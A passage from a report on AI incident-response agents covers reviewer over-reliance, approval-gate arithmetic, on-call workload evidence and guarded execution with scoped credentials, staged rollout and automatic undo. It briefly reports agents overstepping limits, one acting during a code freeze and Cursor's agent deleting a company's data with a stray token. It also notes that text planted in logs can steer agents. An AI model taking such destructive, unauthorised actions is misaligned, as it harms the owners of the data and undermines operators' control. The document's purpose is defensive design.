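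A link to evidence makes checking easier, but Skitka's students had accurate gauges on the same screen and still followed most of the wrong instructions. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it when checking an answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. A link to a graph of the pool limit would make checking that easy, but a link to thousands of log lines probably would not, because the engineer would have to repeat much of the investigation.

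Another model could check the evidence first, but it may also trust false claims. Liu and Gao gave language models pieces of code to audit, along with notes from an analysis program. Some notes falsely stated that a safety check was present, and others that one was missing. Compared with true notes about the same code, the false assurances reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it.

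One model's accuracy on cases with false assurances rose by 12 points when it verified each claim in a separate step and was then shown which claims had failed verification. A second model gained half as much, which could have been due to chance. This evidence is about models rather than engineers, but it suggests that a reviewing agent should check a claim like "the database is healthy" at least as carefully as "the database has failed".

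#### Stated uncertainty

An agent that marks its doubtful conclusions could help engineers decide where to look. Ibrahim and colleagues report that displays of uncertainty affect how much people rely on AI, but that current language models cannot express uncertainty reliably. A stated confidence of 90% is useful only if about nine in ten such diagnoses are right, which a team can check against past incidents.

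Okumura's follow-up question, which asked the models to reconsider their judgment in terms of causal relationships, is easy to add. But self-review made the security agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested less accurate, so a team should check whether the question changes correct diagnoses as well as restoring missing caveats.

#### Deciding before seeing the advice

An engineer could also form a view before reading the agent's. Liu and Gao cite research in which this reduced over-reliance. The main drawback is delay, because requiring a full human diagnosis first would use up most of the time the agent saved at Adobe.

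In a quicker version, the engineer would write down a leading hypothesis, and one reading that would disprove it, while the agent is still working. This would add little delay, since the engineer would otherwise be waiting. A team could use drills to test whether this brief commitment works as well as a full decision.

### The arithmetic of an approval gate

At an approval gate, the number of wrong actions that get through depends on how often the model is wrong and how often the reviewer notices. Suppose 40 of 100 proposed repairs are wrong. That is close to the best model's rate of invalid plans after correct diagnoses in the R2Act test. With a catch rate of 50%, the reviewer rejects 20 wrong proposals and approves the other 20. In general:

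Wrong actions approved = proposals × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If the reviewer also approves all 60 correct proposals, 80 actions go ahead and a quarter of them are wrong. The gate halves the number of wrong actions, but an engineer who sees an approved repair still cannot assume it is right.

| Wrong proposals per 100 | Catch rate | Wrong actions approved | Wrong share of approved actions |
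|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 40 | 40% |
| 40 | 50% | 20 | 25% |
| 40 | 90% | 4 | 6% |
| 10 | 50% | 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 90% | 1 | 1% |

A better model with an average reviewer can do about as well as a poor model with an excellent one. But reviewers may check less carefully as the model improves. If the model's errors fell from 40 to 10 per 100 actions and the share that reviewers caught fell from 50% to 20%, the number of wrong actions getting through would fall from 20 to eight. It would have fallen to five if reviewers had stayed equally alert.

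A second reviewer helps only by catching errors the first one misses. If each caught half the errors independently, ten of the 40 wrong repairs would pass both. If the second tended to miss whatever the first had missed, close to 20 would. In Skitka's study, pairs did no better than people working alone, so a team should not assume that its reviewers are independent.

Rejecting a correct repair also does harm, because the outage continues while someone looks for another. Participants in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers and caught only 37.5% of its wrong ones. At those rates, reviewers given 40 wrong repairs and 60 correct ones would approve 25 of the wrong ones and reject about 11 of the correct ones. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much more harm a wrong repair does than a delay.

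### What a high acceptance rate can mean

Teams can easily count how many proposals their engineers accept, but that number is hard to interpret. Imagine two teams that each approve 95 of 100 proposed repairs.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 5 | 40 |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 5 | 2 |
| Correct proposals rejected | 0 | 3 |
| Catch rate | 100% | 5% |
| Wrong actions approved | 0 | 38 |

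A team with an accurate model and careful reviewers could report a 95% acceptance rate as evidence that engineers trust the agent. So could a team whose reviewers approve almost everything and whose few rejections are no better than chance.

The acceptance rate combines three unknown quantities. If *e* is the model's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *r* the share of correct proposals that reviewers reject, then:

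Acceptance rate = (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*) + *e*(1 − *c*)

Many combinations of *e*, *c* and *r* produce the same result, but a team can measure the catch rate directly by planting known-wrong proposals and counting how many the reviewers reject. Team A would reject nearly all of 20 planted errors, and Team B about one. Planting correct proposals with known outcomes gives *r* in the same way.

With both rates known, the team can estimate how often the model is really wrong. If *R* is the share of ordinary proposals that reviewers reject, then:

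*e* = (*R* − *r*) / (*c* − *r*)

Suppose reviewers reject 50% of planted errors, 5% of planted correct proposals and 14% of ordinary proposals. The estimated error rate among ordinary proposals is (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.50 − 0.05), or 20%. Reviewers miss half of those errors, so about ten of every 100 ordinary proposals are wrong but approved. If reviewers reject planted errors no more often than planted correct proposals, the formula can't be used to estimate the error rate, because their decisions don't distinguish wrong proposals from correct ones.

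A handful of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch mistakes. If they catch 10 of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 27% to 73%. If they catch 50 of 100, the range narrows to 40% to 60%. A team with few incidents could pool results over several months, though its model and reviewers might change in that time.

The planted errors also need to resemble the model's real ones. Reviewers would easily reject a proposal to delete the whole shop, so including it would make the catch rate look too high. Better examples would be restarting a service to fix a DNS fault or restoring the pool limit to an outdated value of 100. Past incidents that the agent got wrong are also a good source of errors to plant.

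Drills are the safest place for this test because engineers can review replayed incidents with an approval button that is not connected to the live system. Planting an error during a real outage would waste time, and could make the outage worse if the software meant to block the error failed. Engineers may be more alert in a drill than at three in the morning, so the measured catch rate is probably closer to their best than to their average. Drills can also train engineers, since experiments suggest that seeing an aid fail affects people's later behaviour more than seeing it succeed.

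Planted proposals measure only errors of commission. To test for omissions, the team can remove an important finding, such as the search server's disk alert, from the agent's report and see whether the engineer still discovers it.

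## Does the model reduce the operator's workload?

Whether a model reduces the operator's workload depends on which parts of on-call work it removes, and diagnosis is only one of them. An engineer who receives a finished diagnosis at three in the morning has less to investigate, but the alert has still woken them and they still have to check the diagnosis.

### What on-call work costs people

Being on call can disturb sleep even if the phone never rings. *The Impact of on-Call Work for Partners' Sleep* attributes this to uncertainty about whether a call will come and what it will involve, and to worry about missing it. *On-call work and health* describes a study of 198 American train engineers, who had more trouble falling and staying asleep when on call. *Individual Differences Limit Predicting Well-being and Productivity Using Software Repositories* (2021) cites research in which a single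 sleepless night made developers' work worse.

Fewer calls may not reduce on-call fatigue. *The Relationship of On-Call Work with Fatigue* (Ziebertz, van Hooff and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 157 Dutch on-call workers, about a fifth of them specialists such as engineers and IT staff. Neither the hours on call nor the number of calls predicted fatigue, but stress about the unpredictability of calls did. A single survey can't establish which caused which. Still, an agent that handles three out of four alerts might do little for an engineer's sleep if the rest could come at any time.

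Frequent alerts also wear people down. Google's *Being On-Call* warns that frequent unimportant alerts can lead engineers to pay less attention to serious ones. If an alert fires four times in a week and an outside system caused the first three, an engineer may be tempted to assume it caused the fourth.

Much of the remaining work is clerical. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving et al., 2026) describes fourteen months of fieldwork in a university's security centre, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. They spent much of each shift copying values from one browser tab to another and waiting. Deciding whether an alert was a real intrusion took only a small fraction of the time.

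Coordination adds to the workload. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu et al., 2026) describes incidents at Meta in which the first responder had to bring in experts on traffic, configuration and other services as the evidence pointed to new parts of the system. An hour-long incident can therefore take many hours of staff time.

### How to measure workload

The NASA-TLX questionnaire asks people to rate a task from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. In the full version, they also compare the scales in pairs and choose the one that contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs. If *r* is the rating on a scale and *w* is the number of times the person chose that scale, then:

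Workload = Σ(*w* × *r*) / 15

For example, an engineer who rates mental demand at 80 and chooses it in all five of its comparisons adds 80 × 5/15, or about 27 points, to the total.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | How demanding a task felt | Disturbed sleep and later follow-up work |
| Pages (urgent alerts) per shift | Interruptions | The length of each incident and the strain of waiting |
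| Time to restore service | How long users are affected | How many people worked on the incident, and how hard |
| Manual steps | How much an engineer has to do by hand | How long each step takes and how difficult it is |
| Working hours per incident | Total effort | Stress and the time of day |

*The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025) reviewed 39 studies of language-model assistants for programmers. Six used the NASA-TLX questionnaire, and their results differed on whether the assistants reduced mental load.

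Time to restore service, a common measure in operations, can be misleading. In *Tales from the VOID*, Nash (2022) uses nearly 2,000 public incident reports to argue that the average time to resolve an incident is unreliable. At Meta, the median time to mitigation differs more than tenfold between types of cause, so the average can change just because the mix of incidents changes. D'Antonio and Xie, whose weekly averages at AWS varied widely, wish they had also measured time to diagnosis.

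Total working hours would be more informative. Google estimates that an incident takes six hours of work on average, including diagnosis, repair, the postmortem and fixing bugs, so it recommends no more than two incidents per 12-hour shift. At Adobe, the agent shortened the average diagnosis by about 16 minutes, which would be about 4% of a six-hour incident. Many of Adobe's alerts probably needed far less than six hours, so the share saved was likely higher. But even if diagnosis were instant, operators would still have to do much of the work on a serious incident.

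### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation can make an operator's job harder. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators had to take over when the automatic controls failed. The argument has several steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to people.
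2. The remaining tasks include abnormal situations, which demand more skill than routine operation.
3. Operators get less practice at the routine tasks that used to build this skill. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn how a system behaves by acting on it and seeing the results.
4. Operators who have not been controlling the plant don't have a detailed picture of its current state. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.
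5. In the meantime, operators have to monitor a machine that the company installed because it does the job better than they do.

Suppose the online shop has 60 incidents a quarter, shared among eight engineers. Of these, 48 are routine and take half an hour each, and 12 are hard and take three hours each, for a total of 60 hours. If an agent takes over all the routine incidents, the number of incidents that people handle falls by 80%, but their working hours fall by only 40%, to 36. Each engineer now handles one or two hard incidents a quarter instead of seven or eight mostly routine ones. The average time people spend per incident triples from one hour to three because only the hard incidents are left.

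Some companies say this division of work helps their engineers. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), an account of network operations, reports that automation greatly reduced the number of incidents needing human attention, so engineers could focus on new kinds of failure. It also says that written playbooks preserve senior engineers' knowledge. The playbooks help when people leave, but reading them doesn't replace practice, and Bainbridge doubted that people could learn such skills from classroom instruction alone.

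Bainbridge's argument applies less directly to language models because the automation of 1983 followed fixed rules, whereas a model can also help with unfamiliar problems. At Anthropic, Claude found a fraud pattern that an experienced engineer would have missed. But agents still tend to do worse on unfamiliar faults, as Clark and colleagues found with the new problems in SREGym. The incidents left to people will therefore probably be harder than average. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

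### Experiments on monitoring and skill

Bainbridge cites experiments by Mackworth (1950) as evidence that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. On-call engineers mostly avoid this problem because alerts notify them when something happens. The problem returns if their job is to watch an agent that closes nearly all alerts correctly.

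Checking a machine's answers can also take more effort than working without it. In an experiment by Ephrath (1980), which Bainbridge cites, a system performed worse when its operator had a computer aid. The operator still made the decisions, and checking the computer's answers was extra work. An engineer who repeats every query in an agent's report takes on similar extra work.

The 2014 meta-analysis supports Bainbridge's concerns about situation awareness and sudden takeovers. It did not examine a gradual loss of skill over months.

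The evidence for skill loss is thinner. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced plant operators changed a setting smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones repeatedly overshot the target. Bainbridge infers that an experienced operator who only monitors may come to perform like a beginner. That is plausible, but the studies compared different people and did not follow anyone whose skills declined. Engineers may also retain knowledge of a service by writing code for it, even if they rarely repair it.

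### Automation in public incident reports

Nash runs the VOID, a database of public incident reports. In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (2024), Nash searched more than 10,000 reports for terms such as "automated", "load balancing" and "retry storm". The search found 459 reports, and closer reading narrowed them to 189. Nash then recorded the roles automation played, such as detecting the problem, contributing to it, hindering the repair or forming part of the solution.

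People had to intervene in 75% of these incidents, much as AWS's engineers later did in the outage of October 2025.

Companies rarely publish a report when software repairs a fault before customers notice, so the database leaves out many of automation's successes, and the 75% figure is not automation's overall failure rate. The analysis also covers many kinds of conventional automation, and a language model may fail in different ways. The analysis does show that engineers still need to understand the automation well enough to work around it or stop it.

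### Trials with security analysts

The clearest evidence that an agent can save work comes from filtering emails. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft product that classifies emails reported by employees as malicious or not. He randomly divided 167 security analysts into three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails to classify. The control group saw the emails in random order. For the second group, the emails the agent had flagged as malicious came first, and the analysts could see its verdicts and reasons. The third group saw the emails in the same order as the second but didn't know an agent had sorted them.

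Bono calculated that analysts would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if they read only those the agent flagged. This assumes that 12% of emails are malicious and the agent makes no mistakes, as in the original sample. If 20% are malicious and the agent is less accurate, they would find 3.1 times as many. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from skipping unflagged emails, and the rest came from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

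The agent's help saved little or no time when analysts had to check every email. They read all 25, and those with the agent's help took only 11% less time than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The assisted analysts spent 53% more time on malicious emails and somewhat less on the others. The help also made some errors harder to catch, as assisted analysts missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% for the control group.

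An agent can also speed up full investigations. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a study carried out in partnership with the company Dropzone AI, compared analysts with and without Dropzone's agent. It reports that those with the agent finished 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), the simulated cases were escalated alerts that needed a person to validate a malicious finding. Neither study included repairing a live service, which takes up much of an on-call engineer's time.

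### Time saved in a security centre

Banstola and colleagues built an agent for the university's security centre, and analysts used it on 108 real tickets. It searched the centre's records and drafted a report, but could not change anything. Three analysts handled 100 of the tickets.

| Analyst | Median time with the agent | Analyst's own estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
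| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes; up to an hour if unfamiliar |
| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine; 20 to 30 if complex |

The researchers estimate that the agent saved these three analysts 30% to 50% of their time. This estimate is uncertain because nobody timed the analysts without the agent, and the analysts chose which tickets to use it on. A5's median time was higher than the estimated time for routine work, although it included interruptions. In interviews, all three said the agent saved them time. A2 used some of that time to examine tickets more thoroughly, so the agent may have improved the quality of the work as well as reducing the workload.

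The agent mostly saved analysts clerical work. They reused at least some of its text in 91% of their final reports, but agreed with its verdict on only 67% of tickets. Many disagreements arose because the agent was uncertain about activity that analysts knew was normal at a university.

At first, the agent reported its search results only as text, and analysts hardly used it. One insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then added screenshots of the original sources, which analysts could check at a glance and attach to their reports. In the last four weeks, analysts used the agent on 47.9% of tickets. Analysts' working schedules and a change to the report's layout also affected this figure, but the screenshots seem to have made checking much easier.

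### Faster recovery with only slightly less effort

Meta's results suggest that an agent can shorten an outage without saving much work. Ghosh and colleagues built Diviner to investigate incidents in the systems that rank and recommend content, but it can't carry out repairs. The researchers compared teams' incidents before and after Diviner had instructions written for those teams' services.

| What Meta measured | Result with Diviner |
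|---|---|
| Time to a first useful hypothesis | 7.0 minutes (median) |
| Time to a final conclusion | About 15 minutes (median) |
| Time from detection to mitigation | About 52% lower |
| Engineers' estimated effort before mitigation | About 15% lower |

Waiting may explain part of the gap between the last two results. Suppose an engineer investigates for 20 minutes, waits 30 minutes for a database specialist, and then they spend 10 minutes on the repair together. If an agent immediately shows that the specialist is needed, and the specialist joins while the engineer is still investigating, the outage lasts 30 minutes instead of 60, even though the engineers do the same amount of work.

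The comparison was observational, so changes in staffing, monitoring or the mix of incidents could explain some of the improvement. Mitigation times fell by only about 0–10% for teams without instructions written for their services. Writing and maintaining those instructions also takes work, which the 15% figure excludes because it counts only effort during an incident. By the time of the report, Meta had been through more than 100 rounds of proposed updates, and people had to approve every change it adopted.

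Other company accounts include less information about effort. *DrP* (2025) describes a Meta platform for automated investigations that reduced the number of manual steps by a factor of 4 to 20 in three simulated scenarios. This count treats reading the results as one step, however long it takes. At AWS, engineers praised the runbook agent for helping them resolve issues sooner, but D'Antonio and Xie did not measure how much work it saved. The agent also suggested runbook changes, which gave engineers more to review.

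### Reviewing a diagnosis or starting from nothing

A finished investigation is most valuable when starting one would be hard, such as at night or when the evidence is spread over many systems. The overnight alarm at Kiro was one such case. Meta now starts some investigations from early warning signs, before an alert reaches an engineer. In matched incidents, this made the agent's output available a median of about half an hour earlier, so an engineer could have a lead to follow as soon as they open their laptop.

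But a report takes time to read, and it may be wrong. If *p* is the chance that it is useful, *s* the time it saves when it is, *v* the time needed to check it and *m* the time lost when it misleads someone, then:

Average time saved = *p* × *s* − *v* − (1 − *p*) × *m*

Diviner gave useful direction in 60% of the investigations that Meta scored. If a useful report saves 20 minutes, checking any report takes five, and a report that isn't useful wastes another ten, the average saving is 12 − 5 − 4, or three minutes per incident. If checking took two minutes, the saving would double to six. If it took ten, the agent would add two minutes of work per incident. The screenshots in the security centre could therefore matter as much as a more accurate model if they make reports faster to check.

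An engineer who joins after the agent has failed also lacks the understanding of the system they would have gained by investigating. They can read the agent's findings, but Bainbridge argues that people respond more slowly when following advice than when working out the steps themselves. This delay matters most in a fast-moving outage and least for a simple fault with clear evidence.

Total workload also depends on the number of incidents. Two speakers in USENIX's *SREcon26 Americas Conference Program* (2026), Michelle Brush of Google and the researcher Nicole Forsgren, expect AI-written code to make systems more complex or lead to more and larger changes. Their abstracts include no incident figures, so how much on-call work this would add is unclear. If an agent reduces the effort per incident by 15%, an 18% rise in incidents would cancel the saving.

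A company can also use the time an agent saves to run more systems with fewer people. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) quotes an executive at NeuBird AI, which sells an incident agent, as saying that smaller teams are managing more infrastructure and that companies cannot hire fast enough. An agent might keep such a team's workload bearable without making it lighter than before.

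Reviewing is probably easier than investigating when the agent's evidence is quick to check, and most of the evidence that it saves time comes from such cases. There is much less evidence that engineers sleep better or do less work overall.

### Keeping skills in practice

Google calls too little on-call work "operational underload" and warns that it can make engineers overconfident or underconfident, and that they may discover gaps in their knowledge only during an incident. It recommends that every engineer be on call at least once or twice a quarter. But if an agent handles all the routine incidents, an engineer could complete a shift without any practice. A team should therefore count the incidents each person has worked on as well as their shifts.

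Drills can replace some of the lost practice. Google trains troubleshooting skills with "Wheel of Misfortune" exercises and tests its response to disasters in an annual company-wide event lasting several days. The SREcon26 programme includes a workshop in which engineers study a staged incident using chat transcripts and videos of the responders. Neither Google's chapter nor the programme reports whether such exercises make people better at handling real outages.

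Bainbridge recommends practising general strategies, because nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of. For example, a drill could give engineers an unfamiliar failure and a runbook that doesn't fit it. They would have to form hypotheses and restore service without knowing the cause. Repeating the same database failure every month would mainly teach them to recognise that failure.

Bainbridge also suggests that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. An operations team could similarly work on some incidents without the agent. This may be harder to arrange once people depend on the agent. After a few months, one analyst in the security centre told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The centre had offered the agent only to analysts with at least six months' experience, to reduce the risk that they would miss its errors. The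 same rule would also give new engineers time to practise without the agent.

Teams can also use unaided work to test whether the agent reduces workload. A team could randomly choose one in five low-severity incidents and withhold the agent's report for the first 15 minutes, unless the problem gets worse or the engineer asks for help. It could then compare these incidents with the rest by counting the hours everyone worked, including follow-up, and asking engineers to complete the NASA-TLX afterwards. Random selection would avoid a weakness of the studies at Meta and the university, where the incidents handled with and without an agent may have differed in other ways.

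## How can the execution of a proposed action be controlled?

Reviewers approve some wrong repairs, so the software that carries out repairs must also limit the harm from wrong ones. In the checkout incident, the agent proposes restoring the configuration from before 17:50. A controlled execution path turns this proposal into one precise change, checks it against the live system, and tries it on a small part of the service first.

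### One rollback, step by step

The agent cannot change the servers directly. It fills in a structured request, and a separate program handles everything after that. Suppose the shop numbers its configurations, the 17:50 deployment was version 318, and the checkout service runs as ten copies.

```
request = {
    action:   "restore_config"
    target:   "checkout"
    current:  318        # pool limit 20
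    restore:  317        # pool limit 200
}

execute(request):
    rule = catalogue.find(request.action, request.target)
    if no rule: stop("not a permitted action")

    lock(request.target, for 20 minutes)
    state = read_live_state(request.target)
    if state.version != request.current: stop("system has changed")

    preview = dry_run(request)
    if preview fails or affects another service: stop("unexpected effect")

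    if rule.needs_approval:
        answer = ask_engineer(request, state, preview)
        if answer is not "yes" within 5 minutes: stop("not approved")

    key = temporary_credentials(request, for 10 minutes)

    for group in [1 copy, 3 more copies, the other 6]:
        apply(request, group, key, only if group still runs request.current)
        result = watch_live_traffic(group, for 2 minutes)
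        if result is no better than before:
            undo(all changed copies, key)
            stop("reversed")

    record("success")
    unlock(request.target)
```

Here, "stop" means the program makes no further changes, releases the lock, records the reason and calls the engineer. Each step prevents some errors but not others.

| Step | Error it prevents | Error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
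| Structured request | A vague order, such as "fix the pool" | A precise request for the wrong repair |
| Catalogue | Deleting the unconfirmed orders | A permitted action that doesn't suit this incident |
| Check of current state | Overwriting a fix that a colleague has just deployed | A change made after the check |
| Dry run | A version that does not exist, or unexpected extra changes | Effects that appear only under load |
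| Approval | A mistake the engineer recognises | A mistake the engineer misses |
| Temporary narrow credentials | A change to some other service | A wrong change to the checkout service |
| Limited first application | Breaking all ten copies at once | Damage to data that the copies share |
| Verification under live traffic | Declaring success after one lucky payment | Harm that appears later or that nobody measures |
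| Stop or reversal | Leaving a harmful configuration in place | Effects that have already left the system |

### Checks before anything changes

A catalogue works best when the model cannot express any other kind of change. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes such a design for applications made of many small services. A read-only agent diagnoses the fault, and a planning agent composes a repair using only seven kinds of operation. A small program then checks the plan's scope, the type of effect each operation has, and whether any operations conflict. If it rejects the plan, it returns the broken rule to the planning agent, which has up to three attempts. Another agent reviews any plan that passes.

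In this design, safety depends on the operations and the checking program, so nobody has to trust the agent. But a plan can pass every check and still be useless. In the checkout incident, for example, a restart would pass but would not correct the pool limit.

The program checks the current state before a repair because a colleague may have deployed a fix since the diagnosis. It compares the live version with the one in the request. The state can still change between this check and the repair, and a gap of that kind led to the DynamoDB outage. The pseudocode therefore repeats the condition in the "apply" step. There, the configuration store compares the version and makes the change as a single operation, so no other change can happen in between.

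A dry run processes a request without saving the result. Kubernetes supports this for many commands, and the output shows what would change. It can reveal a mistyped name or an unintended change to a setting. But the new configuration doesn't take effect, so a dry run cannot show whether the database could handle 2,000 connections if all ten copies opened 200 each.

### What the approver has to see

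Suppose the 17:50 deployment also replaced a payment certificate that was about to expire. A request to "roll back the checkout configuration to fix the pool limit" would describe the repair accurately but wouldn't mention that the rollback also restores the old certificate. Payments would recover, then fail again when that certificate expired. An engineer couldn't catch this from the summary alone, but the dry run lists both changes, so an engineer who sees it could ask for a new configuration that corrects only the pool limit.

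Whether a command is right can also depend on the system's state. For example, restoring version 317 makes sense while 318 is live, but not after a colleague has deployed a fix. An approval should therefore cover one exact command in one known state, and lapse if either changes.

AWS's incident agent links approvals to commands in a similar way. According to the *ApprovalAction* documentation page, the agent pauses at a specific tool call, and the engineer's answer includes identifiers that match it to that call. The page gives "Approve Exact", "Approve Broader" and "Reject" as examples of button labels. A broader approval presumably covers commands that the engineer has not read, which would save time during an incident but weaken the check.

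### Why credentials are stronger than instructions

The model processes an instruction such as "never delete data" as text, along with logs, tickets and anything an outsider has planted in them. It may follow the instruction nearly every time and still fail once, as Replit's agent did during the code freeze. By contrast, the database or cloud provider enforces a credential's permissions. It compares each request with a list of permissions and refuses anything not on the list, whatever text led the model to make the request.

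AWS tells customers that only permission policies truly limit what its agent can access. For Kubernetes, AWS describes giving the agent read-only access without a long-lived credential, and says a team can restrict that access to certain parts of a cluster and revoke it at any time.

In the pseudocode, the key permits one kind of change to one service and expires after ten minutes. The executing program holds the key, so the model cannot copy it into a log or use it for something else. This protection fails if the agent can find another key. Cursor's agent deleted PocketOS's data with a token from an unrelated file, so a team also has to store such tokens where the agent cannot access them.

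Narrow permissions limit where a mistake can do harm, but they don't make the action correct. A key for the checkout configuration would let someone restore a version from last year, unless the key is limited to a specific version.

Separating systems from each other also limits the damage a mistake can do. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) tested agents that configured a computer network through several kinds of interface. More structured interfaces made the agents more reliable, but damage to other customers' networks did not depend on the interface. The network kept each customer's traffic separate, so a mistake could not spread even when customers used overlapping addresses. This was a small pilot, with four to 20 runs per condition. An operations team could similarly keep the shop's test and live systems in separate accounts.

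### Trying the repair on live traffic

Changing one copy of the checkout service first limits a bad configuration to about a tenth of requests. AWS gives the example of a change to tax calculations at checkout, which would reach internal test accounts first and then 5% of production traffic. During an outage, however, watching the first two groups for two minutes each delays the full rollback by four minutes, and some customers cannot pay in that time.

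The unchanged copies make the result easier to interpret. If errors fall on the rolled-back copy but continue on the other nine, the rollback probably caused the improvement. If errors fall on all ten, the evening rush may have ended.

The program also needs enough requests to judge by. If a share *f* of payments still fails, and failures are independent, the chance that *n* payments in a row succeed is:

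(1 − *f*)ⁿ

With a third of payments failing, one test payment would succeed 67% of the time even if the repair had done nothing. Twenty in a row would succeed only about 0.03% of the time. For a fault that affects 1% of payments, all 20 would succeed 82% of the time after an ineffective repair, and about 300 payments would be needed to reduce that chance to 5%. Failures often come in bursts, so the program should watch for longer than this calculation suggests.

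A small first step can't reveal problems that appear only when all the copies change. For example, a database might handle 200 connections from one copy but be overloaded when ten copies each open 200. Shared data is also at risk from the start, because a single faulty copy can write bad records that the others then read.

### How STRATUS undoes failed repairs

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of the agent that could undo failed repairs in the SREGym tests. The agent consists of four smaller ones: a detection agent and a diagnosis agent that can only read, a mitigation agent that plans and makes changes, and an undo agent that reverses them. Ordinary code selects which one runs next.

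STRATUS treats each attempt at a repair as a transaction, which means a group of commands that it keeps or reverses as a whole. It records the state of the system, runs up to 20 commands, and then compares the severity of the problem with its severity at the start. Severity, μ, is a weighted sum:

μ = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service agreements + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The system keeps a repair if the severity, μ, is no higher after the attempt than before, and undoes it otherwise. A complete outage has infinite severity, so the system always undoes a repair that causes one.

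Suppose all three weights are 1. The checkout incident has four alerts, including the one about the search server's disk, and one broken service agreement, so μ is 5. Rolling back the configuration clears everything except the disk alert, which reduces μ to 1, so STRATUS keeps the change. If the agent restarted the shared database instead and seven more alerts fired, μ would rise to 12 and STRATUS would undo what it could.

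#### What the guarantee covers

Chen and colleagues prove that severity never ends up above its initial level, a property they call Transactional No-Regression. The proof depends on three assumptions:

- Only one agent can change the system at a time.
- Undoing a repair restores the earlier state exactly.
- Each attempt has a limited number of commands.

The proof goes through the incident step by step. Reading the system does not change severity. STRATUS keeps a repair only if the repair has not raised severity, and undoing a repair returns severity to its earlier value. Severity after each step is therefore never higher than at the start.

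Severity can still rise during an attempt. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty software image raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, before the undo brings it back to 15. The proof leaves out the two higher values because other agents never see them, but customers would experience them.

The guarantee also covers only what μ counts. If the agent could delete the shop's unconfirmed orders, the backlog alert would clear, μ would fall from 5 to 4, and the rule would keep the deletion. The rule would also keep a useless change, since μ doesn't have to fall. An unrelated alert that fires at the wrong moment could cause STRATUS to undo a good repair. That may be one reason unrelated disturbances reduced its success rate in SREGym when it used Sonnet 4.6.

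#### How the undo works

Before each change, STRATUS saves the state of the affected object on a stack. To undo an attempt, its undo agent restores the saved states in reverse order, without making any choices. If the agent patched a service twice, for example, the undo restores the version from before the second patch and then the one from before the first. Kubernetes makes this fairly simple because engineers describe the state they want, and the software works to bring the system into that state.

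STRATUS forbids any change that has no matching undo. It rejects some destructive commands, such as deleting a whole section of a cluster, and makes others recoverable. For instance, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It also blocks commands that open an interactive session or chain several commands together, because these are hard to check. Without such blocks, 10.5% of the commands it ran with GPT-4o would have made it hang.

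STRATUS decides whether it has finished by checking that the alert has cleared, user requests succeed and all components are healthy. Combining these checks can catch a false recovery. In one test, every copy of a service appeared healthy, but 115 of 117 simulated requests failed because the service was running the wrong program. The agent continued investigating and corrected the program, and the next 120 requests all succeeded.

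#### Results

Chen and colleagues tested the system on the AIOpsLab and ITBench benchmarks. They also tested a version that retried without undoing its failed attempts and a version that made only one attempt. All three versions used GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

| Version | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Full STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
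| One attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |

The best competing agent solved 46.2% of the problems on AIOpsLab and 9.2% on ITBench. STRATUS took an average of 13.5 minutes per AIOpsLab problem, compared with under four for that agent, and cost about four times as much.

On AIOpsLab, retrying from the state left by a failed repair solved only one more problem than not retrying, while undoing the repair and retrying from the original state solved seven more. This is probably because failed repairs leave new faults that make the next attempt harder.

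The undo made no difference to STRATUS's success rate on ITBench. In eight problems, STRATUS relied on the repeated restarts that Clark and colleagues criticised, so it had less need of an undo. It also noticed and corrected many of its own bad changes on the next attempt.

The AIOpsLab result is less certain than it looks because the test had only 13 problems and 69.2% was the best score among five settings for the randomness of the model's output. The other four settings scored between 33.3% and 56.4%. Newer models may also need to undo actions less often if more of their first attempts succeed.

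*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, found that the evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. It is therefore unclear how often such rollbacks would work in production.

### What undo cannot reverse

Undoing a repair at best returns the system to its state during the incident. If the rollback to version 317 causes new errors, reversing it brings back version 318 and the limit of 20 connections, so an engineer still has to find another repair.

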